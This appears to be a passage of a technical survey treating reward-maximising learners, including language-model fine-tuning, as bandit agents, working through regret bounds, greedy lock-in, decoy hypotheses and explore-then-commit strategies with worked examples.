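# Reward-maximising learners as bandit agents: can a system that only optimises reward learn the best action?

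## The bandit problem and three ways to maximise reward

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it can learn only by trying them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the simplest possible problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several slot machines wants to put most of his coins into the one that pays best, but he has to spend coins to find out which one it is.

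In 1933, the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to successive patients to cure as many as possible, according to an article in The Conversation. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) credits Robbins with introducing the bandit problem in 1952. Economists and statisticians have since applied it to pricing, clinical trials and research budgets. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Slivkins reports a surge of work over the previous fifteen to twenty years.

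Most of what follows needs only a small example, in which an agent chooses between two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The agent has no access to these probabilities. In each round it pulls one arm and observes that arm's reward, but not the reward the other arm would have given.

Anyone who builds a system to maximise reward needs to know whether it learns to choose the action that the reward signal ranks highest, and whether that action is the one its designers want. Bandit theory is mostly about the first question. Showing that a learner finds the top-ranked action does not show that its designers want that action.

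### Arms, policies and regret

An *arm* is one of the actions open to the agent. Write $a_t$ for the arm the agent pulls in round $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward it gets. The *mean reward* of an arm is its average payment over very many pulls:

$$\mu(a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a_t = a].$$

The best arm $a^*$ is the one with the largest mean, $\mu^* = \mu(a^*)$. In the example the means are 0.7 and 0.5, so $\mu^* = 0.7$.

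A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an arm. It takes the history of pulls and rewards and gives each arm a probability, $\pi_t(a) = P(a_t = a \mid a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. "Always pull the first arm" is a policy, and so is "repeat the last arm if it gave a reward, otherwise switch".

*Regret* is the reward lost, summed over rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm. After $T$ rounds it is

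$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu(a_t)]\big) = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\,\mathbb{E}[n_T(a)],$$

where $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$ is the gap between an arm and the best one, and $n_T(a)$ counts how often the agent has pulled that arm. The right-hand form, which *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) uses, makes the example easy to compute: regret is 0.2 times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. An agent that pulls the worse arm 1,000 times has lost 200 units of reward on average. Regret counts the cost of learning as well as its result. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that this suits the medical case, where every patient treated along the way matters and a good final recommendation does not make up for them.

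The rate at which regret grows matters most. *Linear regret* grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For some constant $c > 0$, $R_T \geq cT$ once $T$ is large, so the average loss per round does not approach zero. *Sublinear regret* grows more slowly, so that $R_T/T \to 0$. For example, an agent that pulled the worse arm only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have a regret of about $0.2\sqrt{T}$. Its regret would be 20 after ten thousand rounds and 200 after a million, while its average loss per round would fall from 0.002 to 0.0002.

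Agents that behave very differently can all have linear regret. An agent stuck on the worse arm loses 0.2 per round, and one that always chooses between the arms at random loses 0.1. An agent that has identified the better arm but still chooses at random in one round out of ten loses 0.01 per round. Its regret is also linear, although it pulls the better arm 95 per cent of the time. A proof of linear regret therefore does not by itself show that the learner has settled on the wrong action.

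No agent can guarantee zero regret whatever the arms' reward probabilities. "Always pull the first arm" has no regret if the first arm is the better one and linear regret if it is not. For agents that do well in both cases, regret must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* uses this bound as the standard for solving the problem.

The difficulty comes from a tension between two uses of each pull. *Exploitation* is choosing the arm with the highest average reward so far. *Exploration* is trying another arm because it might give higher rewards in the future (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). Let $\hat\mu_t(a)$ be the average reward the agent has seen from arm $a$ before round $t$. The agent exploits when $a_t$ maximises $\hat\mu_t$ and explores when it pulls any other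 arm. The tension would disappear if the agent saw every arm's reward in every round, since it could then pull the best-looking arm and keep learning about the rest. Under bandit feedback, an arm produces no data unless the agent pulls it, so a wrong estimate of an unpulled arm stays wrong.

### What "maximising reward" can mean

Descriptions of AI systems as "reward maximisers" run together at least three procedures.

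A *greedy agent* always chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward, $a_t = \arg\max_a \hat\mu_t(a)$. It maximises reward in the sense that no other arm looks better for the current round. Because it ignores the information a pull would provide, a few unlucky draws can leave it on the worse arm forever, which is called lock-in.

A planning agent chooses its whole course of action to make the expected long-run sum as large as possible. It needs more equipment than the greedy agent does: a prior belief about what the arms might pay, a way to update that belief, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then maximises

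$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\right],$$

with the expectation taken under its own beliefs. Information now has a price the agent may be willing to pay. Suppose it knows that one arm pays 0.5 on average, and believes that the other has a mean of either 0.7 or 0.2, with equal odds. The uncertain arm looks worse (0.45 against 0.5), so a greedy agent leaves it alone. A planner with two rounds to go and no discounting does the same: two pulls of the known arm bring 1.00 on average, while trying the uncertain arm first, and keeping to it only if it pays, brings 0.99. With three rounds to go the order flips. The known arm brings 1.50, and starting with the uncertain arm about 1.53, because one more round is left in which to use a good discovery.

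So a planner explores only while it expects exploring to increase its reward. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, show that this can lead it to settle on the worse arm. In their model, the best possible plan begins with the unknown arm and abandons it for good after enough bad results. Some agents for whom the unknown arm is better have bad luck and quit, even though their plan was the best available given their beliefs and the evidence.

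The third procedure neither ranks estimates nor plans. *Policy gradient* training adjusts the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises expected reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, its weights), and training climbs the slope of

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\mu(a).$$

The trainer does not know $\mu$ and so works from samples: draw an action, observe $r_t$, and move $\theta$ by $\eta\, r_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. In the example let $p$ be the probability of the better arm, set by a single parameter through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A payment of 1 from the better arm raises $\theta$ by $\eta(1-p)$. A payment of 1 from the worse arm lowers it by $\eta p$. A payment of 0 changes nothing. Each arm, good or bad, gets more likely whenever it pays. The better arm pays more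 often, and this is the whole reason why the average movement is in the right direction:

$$\eta\,[\,0.7\,p(1-p) - 0.5\,p(1-p)\,] = 0.2\,\eta\,p(1-p).$$

The average push is always towards the better arm, but it shrinks as the learner becomes less likely to choose that arm. At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.05\eta$, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about $0.002\eta$. At $p = 0$ there is no push, because the learner never samples the arm and so never receives a reward that would strengthen it. Learning therefore depends on the starting policy's coverage, meaning how readily it produces a good action, in a way that it does not for an agent that can decide to try an arm.

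Results about one of these learners do not carry over to the others. A proof that greedy agents get stuck does not apply to an agent that explores on purpose. A theorem about planners assumes a prior and a discount factor, which a policy gradient learner lacks. Foster and Rakhlin leave policy gradient methods out of their monograph, although they call them the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning. They say that the existing guarantees assume data that already cover the relevant situations, and that little is known about how such methods explore outside fairly simple settings.

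### Training a language model as a contextual bandit

The plain bandit assumes that one arm is best in every round. Thompson's patients differ, and a treatment that helps one may harm another. In a *contextual bandit* the agent sees some information $x_t$, the context, before it chooses. Mean reward becomes a function of both, $\mu(x,a)$, a policy becomes a rule $\pi(a \mid x)$ from contexts to arm probabilities, and regret compares the agent with the best choice for each context:

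$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu(x_t,a) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(x_t,a_t)]\Big).$$

If the 0.7 and 0.5 arms swap average rewards for half of the patients, using either arm on everyone gives an average reward of 0.6, while a policy that uses information about each patient to choose the better arm averages 0.7.

Much of the reward training of language models fits this form. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but trainers often grade only the finished response, so the whole response can be treated as one decision. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, treat the prompt as the context, a complete response as an arm, generating it as a pull, and the grade as the reward. Training on 32 prompts at once, with one response to each, is then a round in which 32 contexts arrive together. Hu, Xie and colleagues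 (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, observe that with a single training prompt the context never changes, so the problem is a plain bandit.

Training a language model can be treated as a bandit problem for two reasons. First, the only thing that changes between tokens in a response is that the text gets longer, so the whole sequence can count as one action. Second, the answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit exactly when actions do not affect the next state. Machine translation researchers were already treating a full translated sentence as a single action before large language models arrived. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the training signal comes from people's judgements, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning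 from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which the model gives at least two responses to a prompt and the feedback is a comparison between them.

*REBEL* (2024) points out that the number of arms in this bandit grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. No learner can try each arm once, so learning depends on the arms being related, so that strengthening one response also strengthens others like it. Rewards can be much more informative than in the two-arm example, where a reward of 1 is weak evidence that an arm is the better one, since the worse arm also gives 1 half of the time. When a reliable checker marks a mathematics answer right or wrong, a single reward of 1 identifies an optimal arm, and there may be many such arms. The hard part is then producing a correct response at all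 and, beyond that, answering prompts that were not in training.

Small experiments suggest that the description fits but does not guarantee success. Hu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a single school mathematics problem, with one response per round, and its chance of answering correctly rose from around 0.1 to 1 in about 200 rounds. Xie and colleagues trained three small models on larger sets of problems. All three improved greatly on the grade-school set, but one, OLMo, stayed at 0.25 on the harder MATH problems.

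The bandit description stops fitting when a model acts over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts training on single responses, where the episode ends once the model answers, with training agents that take many actions in a world that changes in response. Foster and Rakhlin similarly distinguish a contextual bandit learner, which takes the sequence of contexts as given, from a full reinforcement learning agent, which also aims to control what comes next. For example, a coding agent that deletes a file in its third step has changed what it can do in its fourth. Bandit problems also have no traps, which are situations the learner can't leave once it enters them. A bad pull loses one round's reward, but every arm is still available in the next round. This assumption makes exploration look less risky than it often is.

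An arm's rewards can also change over time. Fryer and Harms study an arm that gets worse while the agent isn't choosing it, as a student's prospects do when she stops working. The best action can also differ from one step to the next when an opponent adapts, and according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, the standard definition of regret is then no longer adequate.

### When the signal ranks the wrong arm first

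So far we have measured success by the reward signal. Suppose that the two arms are treatments and that the reward is 1 when a patient reports feeling better the next morning. The 0.7 arm is a painkiller, and the 0.5 arm cures more people. Let $u(a)$ be the chance of a cure, which is what the designers care about. A learner with sublinear regret in $\mu$ then has linear regret in $u$, because the better it learns, the more consistently it prescribes the painkiller. Choosing between the treatments at random would cure more patients.

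According to the article in The Conversation, the hope behind reward training is that an agent rewarded only when it does what people want will learn reward-maximising actions that accomplish what they want. Rewarding the agent only in those cases is a strong condition, and the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, even if true, would not show that the condition is met.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how a checker's mistakes can make the two rankings differ. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In bandit terms, $J$ is the gap in mean reward between a right answer and a wrong one. In their model of policy gradient training, the probability of wrong answers falls to 0 if $J$ is positive, though more slowly with a noisier checker, and rises to 1 if $J$ is negative. When they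 trained a small model on Python programming with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. The finding that noise only slows learning while $J$ is positive assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If it accepts one particular wrong answer every time, and correct answers nine times in ten, that wrong answer has the highest mean reward, however accurate the checker is on average.

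In many-step tasks, the reward signal may not reflect something the designers care about. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes the courses of action that are possible in a task environment from the smaller set that meets the requirements on how to do the task, whereas the task reward depends on outcomes. The same sequence of actions, with the same result and reward, can meet those requirements if the agent is authorised and violate them if it is not. An agent that learns from the task reward alone has no data that distinguishes the two cases, however thoroughly it explores.

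## Proofs about agents that never explore

A greedy agent needs at least one sample of each arm before it can start, because an arm without samples has no average. In the running example, the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the worse arm with probability 0.5. If the agent starts with exactly one sample of each, then with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1. The agent then pulls the worse arm forever. The better arm's average stays at 0 because only another pull could change it, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 because it includes the initial 1. Even after 100 further pulls without a reward, the worse arm's average is 1/101.

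In these runs the agent loses 0.2 per round, so expected regret over all runs is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round. Regret therefore grows linearly, reaching at least 300 after ten thousand rounds.

The true figure is higher, because other starts can also end badly. Suppose the agent breaks ties at random:

| First sample of the better arm | First sample of the worse arm | Probability | What the agent does next |
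|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | Pulls the better arm forever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | Pulls the worse arm forever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Chooses at random until one arm pays, then pulls that arm forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | Depends on later rewards; it can end on either arm |

After two zeros, the worse arm is the first to give a reward with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.35), or 5/12. This raises the probability of lock-in by about 0.06, to at least 0.21, and the expected loss to at least 0.04 per round.

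An overestimate corrects itself, because the agent keeps pulling the arm, but an underestimate does not. Proofs that greedy agents fail exploit this asymmetry.

Lock-in is a failure as measured by the reward signal. In the medical version of the example, the 0.5 arm cures more patients than the 0.7 painkiller, so an agent stuck on the 0.5 arm prescribes the better treatment. But it does so only because an unlucky sample happened to offset a badly chosen signal.

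### Lock-in with more initial data

One remedy is to start with more samples of each arm. This quickly weakens the argument above, which relies on every initial sample of the better arm being 0. With $N_0$ samples of each arm, this has probability $(1-\mu_1)^{N_0}$, where $\mu_1$ is the better arm's mean. In the example, that is 0.3 for one sample, 0.0024 for five, and about six in a million for ten.

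Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that lock-in is much more likely than this. They modelled customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier ratings, choose one of two products and rate it. No customer has a reason to try a product for the sake of later customers. If each picks the product with the higher average rating, the customers together act as one greedy agent.

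Lock-in can happen even if the better arm has sometimes paid out, as long as its average is lower than the worse arm's average ever gets. If the agent in the example starts by sampling each arm ten times, the better arm pays at most three times with probability 0.0106, which leaves its average at 0.3 or below. A standard random-walk calculation shows that the worse arm's average never falls below 1/3, in any round, with probability 0.38. If both happen, the agent never pulls the better arm again. The two events are independent because they concern the rewards of different arms, so the probability of lock-in is at least 0.0106 × 0.38, or about 0.004, which is almost 700 times the figure from the all-zeros argument.

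The general proof has the same structure. It sets two thresholds slightly below the worse arm's mean $\mu_2$, at distances proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, and asks for the better arm's initial average to fall below the lower threshold while the worse arm's average stays above the upper one forever. An average of $N_0$ samples typically misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so if the arms are about that close, the better arm's bad start has a probability that does not shrink as $N_0$ grows. The chance that the worse arm's average never dips below its threshold is at least proportional to the distance between the threshold and $\mu_2$, which is where a factor of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ comes from. With $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, the result is

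$$P(\text{the agent never pulls the better arm again}) \;\geq\; \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-c_2 N_0 \Delta^2}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on how far the two means are from 0 and 1. The proof also requires $N_0$ to exceed a constant that depends only on these distances.

When the gap is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponential factor hardly matters, and quadrupling the data only halves the bound. When the gap is larger, the bound falls exponentially, because enough samples of two clearly different arms will show which one is better. For a gap of 0.2, the change happens at around 25 samples per arm, ignoring constants. Extra data therefore protects a greedy agent well against large mistakes but poorly against small ones, which reduce reward only slightly per round but recur in every round.

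Banihashem and colleagues show that, with more than two arms, the agent can abandon several of the best arms at once, although their bound shrinks as the number of abandoned arms grows.

### Optimism, pessimism and prior beliefs

People who read reviews do not simply compare averages. Some give a new product the benefit of the doubt, and others avoid anything with few ratings. To cover such behaviour, Banihashem and colleagues let each agent score an arm with any number in the interval

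$$\hat\mu(a) \pm \sqrt{\eta/n(a)},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the arm's average so far, $n(a)$ is its number of samples and $\eta$ sets the width. The agent then chooses the arm with the highest score. With $\eta = 1$ and 25 samples, the score can differ from the average by up to 0.2. A purely greedy agent has $\eta = 0$. An optimist uses the top of the interval and a pessimist the bottom, and agents may also differ from one another, favour recent ratings or pick scores at random within the interval.

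An optimistic agent explores a little, because arms with few samples get a larger bonus. But for any fixed $\eta$, its regret is still linear, because the probability of lock-in has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of rounds. This bound shrinks like $e^{-O(\eta)}$ as $\eta$ grows. The exponential rate is the best possible, because regret for optimistic agents has an upper bound of matching form. Avoiding linear regret requires a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm.

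Pessimism does not help. If every agent is pessimistic and there are enough initial samples, the lower bound on lock-in is the same as for greedy agents, whatever the value of $\eta$. But a few optimists in a mixed population help a great deal, because they keep sampling the better arm and everyone else sees the results. If each agent is an optimist with probability $q$, regret for a given pair of arms is at most of order $T e^{-\Omega(\eta)} + \eta/q$, as long as the other agents' pessimism stays within a fixed limit.

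The same authors simulated two arms with means of 0.55 and 0.45, and then of 0.51 and 0.49, over 1,000 rounds and with 1,000 repetitions. In a substantial share of runs, the agents got stuck on the worse arm, and this share was larger for less optimistic agents. Failures among more optimistic agents were still visible over 10,000 rounds.

Even an agent with accurate prior beliefs may never explore. Suppose that nature draws the two means from some distribution, and that the agent knows this distribution, updates by Bayes' rule and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. If the first arm looks better at the start, with an expected advantage of $\Delta_P = \mathbb{E}[\mu_1 - \mu_2] > 0$, then with probability at least $\Delta_P$ the agent never tries the second arm.

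The proof is short. Let $Z_t$ be the first arm's expected advantage given everything seen before round $t$. The agent tries the second arm only when $Z_t$ is 0 or less. On average, a Bayesian does not expect new evidence to move its beliefs in either direction, so $Z_t$ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. Now stop the process when the agent first tries the second arm, or at the end if it never does. By a theorem on martingales, the expected value of $Z$ at the stopping point is still $\Delta_P$. In runs where the agent has tried the second arm, $Z$ is at most 0 at that point. In all other runs it is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. So

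$$\Delta_P \;\leq\; 0 \cdot P(\text{tries the second arm}) + 1 \cdot P(\text{never tries it}).$$

If the arms have prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent never tries the second arm in at least a tenth of cases. In some of those cases the second arm is worse and the agent loses nothing. But if the prior gives every combination of means at least some minimum density, the second arm is much better often enough that regret averaged over the prior grows linearly. The agent's beliefs are correct in this model, so it fails only because it maximises just the current round's expected reward. Mistaken priors do not prevent this failure. When the true means are fixed and the agent starts with any independent Beta priors, its behaviour falls within the interval model above, for some constant $\eta$.

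### Agents that make several choices each

Real customers often choose more than once, so they may try an uncertain arm to inform their own later choices, like the planner with three rounds to go. If every agent explores a little for this reason, the exploration might add up and prevent lock-in.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that a series of self-interested agents usually does not learn the best action. In their model, each agent knows all earlier results, makes $m \geq 2$ consecutive choices between two arms, planned to maximise its own expected utility, and then leaves. Utility can be the sum of the agent's rewards, the best of them, the worst of them, or any other non-constant function of the rewards that ignores their order and never falls when a reward rises. Each pull carries a small penalty, and agents may skip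 rounds. The model applies, for example, to people who try several prompts on an AI system to get a task done and share what worked.

For any fixed $m$ and a small enough cost, there is a positive probability that the arm that looks worse at the start is better by a clear margin and that agents pull it only a limited number of times. Expected regret under the prior therefore grows linearly with the number of agents.

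The limit follows from how much an agent can learn before its last choice. Suppose that $m = 5$ and that agents start with a uniform prior on the second arm, so they expect it to succeed half the time, while the first arm looks slightly better. If the second arm fails in its first five pulls, its expected reward drops to 1/7. An agent could then see at most four successes from it before its last choice, which would raise the estimate only to 5/11, still below the initial 1/2. As long as the first arm's estimate has stayed high enough, no results from the second arm could lead an agent to prefer it in time to benefit. So the agent does not try it, and neither do later agents, who have the same evidence about it.

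There are exceptions in which indifference leads to useful exploration. If agents can't skip rounds and care only about their best reward, an agent that gets a 1 on its first try has nothing left to gain, so it is indifferent about its other choices. If it breaks these ties at random, it keeps sampling both arms, and the population learns. The same happens when agents care only about their worst reward and the first one is 0.

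The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, and how the true probability changes with $m$ is an open question. For agents with long horizons, the result therefore shows little more than that failure is possible.

### Related arms and decoys

In many problems, unlike those above, pulling one arm gives the agent information about another. For example, a shop that learns how many people buy at one price learns something about demand at nearby prices. If the arms are related in this way, a greedy agent might learn about the best arm without pulling it.

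Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens. The agent in their model has a finite list $\mathcal{F}$ of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $f$ assigns a mean reward between 0 and 1 to every arm and has a single best arm. The truth, $f^*$, is on the list, but the agent doesn't know which hypothesis it is. Rewards are the true means plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. After some warm-up data (which amounts to a short exploration phase of fixed length), the agent in each round picks the hypothesis that best fits all rewards so far,

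$$f_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{s<t} \big(f(a_s) - r_s\big)^2,$$

and pulls the arm that $f_t$ ranks highest.

Whether the agent succeeds depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*. A decoy is a hypothesis $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best arm $a_{\text{dec}}$ is suboptimal in truth, and which is nevertheless right about what that arm pays:

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*).$$

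A problem without decoys is called *self-identifiable*. In such a problem, knowing any suboptimal arm's true mean is enough to conclude that the arm is suboptimal, because under every hypothesis on the list where the arm has that mean, some other arm has a higher mean.

For a small example, modelled on one from the paper's appendix, suppose the agent considers three hypotheses about the arms in the running example and A is true:

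| Hypothesis | Mean of the first arm | Mean of the second arm | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.7 | 0.5 | First |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | Second |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | Second |

Hypotheses B and C both recommend the second arm, which is the wrong one. An agent that follows C gets an average reward of about 0.5 from that arm, but C predicts 0.7, so C fits the data worse and worse and the agent eventually drops it. An agent that follows B also gets about 0.5 on average, which is what B predicts. The agent could distinguish B from A only by pulling the first arm, which B recommends against, so B is a decoy for A. Checking the agent's predictions against its recent rewards would not reveal the error.

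If the list contains only A and B, the probability of lock-in depends only on the first arm's data, because both hypotheses make the same prediction for the second arm. With one warm-up sample, the agent adopts B if that sample is below 0.5, the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7. This happens with probability 0.42 if the first arm has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 1. The agent then never pulls the first arm again and loses an average of 0.2 per round. Its overall expected regret is therefore 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.08 per round.

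If B is true instead, the agent may still start with A and pull the first arm, but this arm pays 0.3 on average, while A predicts 0.7. As the samples accumulate, their average falls below 0.5 and the agent switches to B. A is not a decoy for B, because an agent that follows A pulls the arm that A is wrong about.

If the list contains only hypotheses A and C, greedy learning works whichever is true. Under both hypotheses, the two arms' means add up to 1.2, so an agent that learns the second arm's mean is 0.5 can infer that the first arm's mean is 0.7.

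### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Gamma(f)$ be the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between $f$ and another hypothesis on the list. The theorem uses $\Gamma(f)$ to measure how easy the hypotheses are to tell apart. Let $K$ be the number of arms and $T_0$ the number of warm-up rounds.

If the problem is self-identifiable, then with any warm-up data the greedy agent's expected regret satisfies

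$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \;\leq\; T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^{2} O(\log t).$$

If the list contains a decoy, and the warm-up data consist of one sample per arm, then the agent chooses the decoy arm in every later round with some probability $p_{\text{dec}} > 0$, where

$$p_{\text{dec}} \;\geq\; e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2(f_{\text{dec}}))}.$$

Expected regret is then at least $(t - T_0)\, p_{\text{dec}}\, \big(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big)$, which is linear in $t$. Every problem in the model belongs to one of these two cases.

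To prove that the agent succeeds when there are no decoys, suppose it has pulled a suboptimal arm on the order of $K \log t / \Gamma(f^*)^2$ times. The arm's average reward is then very probably within $\Gamma(f^*)/2$ of its true mean. Any hypothesis that gives this arm a different mean is off from the average by at least $\Gamma(f^*)/2$, and over so many samples its total error exceeds that of the true hypothesis. So the best-fitting hypothesis must give this arm its true mean. Since the problem is self-identifiable, any such hypothesis gives another arm a higher mean, so the agent does not pull this one. The agent therefore pulls each suboptimal arm only a logarithmic number of times.

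To prove failure with a decoy, Slivkins and colleagues define two events:

- $E_1$: for every arm other than the decoy arm, the single warm-up sample falls within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of what the decoy predicts.
- $E_2$: the decoy arm's average reward stays within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of its true mean in every round after the warm-up.

When both events happen, the data on every arm lie closer to the decoy's prediction than to the prediction of any hypothesis that disagrees with the decoy about that arm. On the decoy arm, this is because the decoy's prediction is true. So the decoy fits best, and the agent pulls the decoy arm. That pull adds data only about the decoy arm, which $E_2$ already covers, so the same happens in every later round. The events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has positive probability, so lock-in has positive probability too.

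In the table, with all three hypotheses on the list, $\Gamma$ for the decoy B is 0.2. $E_1$ then requires the first arm's warm-up sample to land between 0.2 and 0.4, which has probability about 0.07. $E_2$ is much less likely, because the second arm's average has to stay within 0.1 of 0.5 even in the early rounds, when it is computed from a few very noisy samples.

The theorem may therefore guarantee only a tiny probability of failure. With ten arms and $\Gamma = 0.1$, the ratio $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000, and $e^{-1000}$ is too small to matter in any real system. The actual probability can be much higher, as the 0.42 for the list with only A and B shows, but the theorem does not prove this. Linear regret can also mean only a small loss. An agent that locks in once in a billion runs and then loses 0.2 per round has linear regret, but its expected loss after a million rounds is only 0.0002. Slivkins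 and colleagues note that guarantees of a failure probability that is not extremely small exist for only a few reward structures, including the unrelated arms that Banihashem and colleagues analysed in 2023.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one and that the agent fits its hypotheses by least squares. A more general version, which covers reinforcement learning over many steps, uses maximum likelihood instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model playing a bandit game behaves like such an agent.

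### How common decoys are

Decoys are common in the standard structures of bandit theory, even though the arms in these structures are related. Suppose that each arm is a setting of two switches, that the reward is the sum of the switches' contributions, and that flipping a switch reverses the sign of its contribution. The first switch truly contributes 0.5 when up and the second 0.25 when up, so the best setting is up-up, with a reward of 0.75, while up-down gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A false hypothesis is that the first switch contributes 0.125 when up and the second 0.125 when down. Under this hypothesis, up-down is the best setting and its reward is 0.25, which matches its true reward. The hypothesis is therefore a decoy, even though the agent knows that rewards are additive.

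Slivkins and colleagues use this construction to show that almost all linear bandit problems with at least two dimensions have decoys if the parameters lie on a finite grid. They show the same for problems where rewards are a polynomial in one number, such as a price, and for problems where the agent knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. A separate theorem covers infinite lists of hypotheses, but it leaves some borderline cases undecided.

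### When greedy agents succeed

There are good reasons to want a greedy agent to work, because exploration gives some current users a worse experience to benefit later ones and makes systems more complicated to build. Platforms also can't force customers to try products. Slivkins and colleagues report that large-scale experiments have given mixed results, with greedy agents doing well in some settings.

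Varied contexts are the best-understood reason for success. In a contextual bandit, a decoy must correctly predict the expected reward of its recommended policy in every context, which is harder than being right about one arm. Suppose that each treatment for each patient has a dose and a duration, and that the expected reward is $\theta_1 \times \text{dose} + \theta_2 \times \text{days}$ with unknown $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Because its patients differ, the agent gives one group a dose of 2 for 1 day and sees an average reward of 0.5, and gives another group a dose of 1 for 1 day and sees 0.3. Only $\theta_1 = 0.2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.1$ fit both results, so the agent can calculate the expected reward of every other treatment without deliberately exploring.

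Slivkins and colleagues prove that linear contextual problems are always self-identifiable if each arm's features vary enough to span all dimensions and vary independently across arms. Small random variations around a single context are enough. This helps explain why Kannan, Bastani, Raghavan and their co-authors had earlier found near-optimal regret for greedy agents under similar conditions.

The argument depends on both the variety and the formula. If the agent wrongly concludes that an ingredient found in only one treatment is harmful, it stops using that treatment, and data from the other treatments can't correct the mistake, however varied the patients. If the agent knows only that similar patients respond similarly to similar treatments, it can't extrapolate to treatments unlike those it has tried, and almost all contextual problems of this kind have decoys.

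Greedy agents can also do well when there are many arms. Banihashem and colleagues cite work by Bayati and co-authors and by Jedor and co-authors, who found sublinear regret in several such settings, for instance when the number of arms is much larger than $\sqrt{T}$ and their means are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 such arms, about 50 have means above 0.95. The agent will abandon many of these after bad luck, but it only has to stay with one of them to lose less than 0.05 per round. This depends on many arms being nearly as good as the best one. If one arm out of 1,000 is good and the rest are equally bad, an agent that abandons the good arm has only bad ones left.

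Slivkins and colleagues prove that, in a self-identifiable problem, regret is sublinear for every algorithm that never pulls an arm once the data have identified its mean with high confidence and shown the arm to be suboptimal. This rule excludes an agent that pulls the same arm forever regardless of evidence, but it allows some very poor strategies, such as staying with an arm for as long as some hypothesis consistent with the data ranks it first. Under this theorem, if a greedy agent avoids linear regret for every choice of warm-up data, so does any other algorithm that obeys the rule, even one not designed to seek high rewards.

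## Proofs about agents that stop exploring after a fixed time

An explore-then-commit agent starts by pulling each arm $m$ times, much like a greedy agent with extra initial data. It then pulls the arm with the higher average reward in every later round. This is the simplest form of finite exploration.

Suppose that $m = 50$ in the running example, where the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. The difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of

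$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.096.$$

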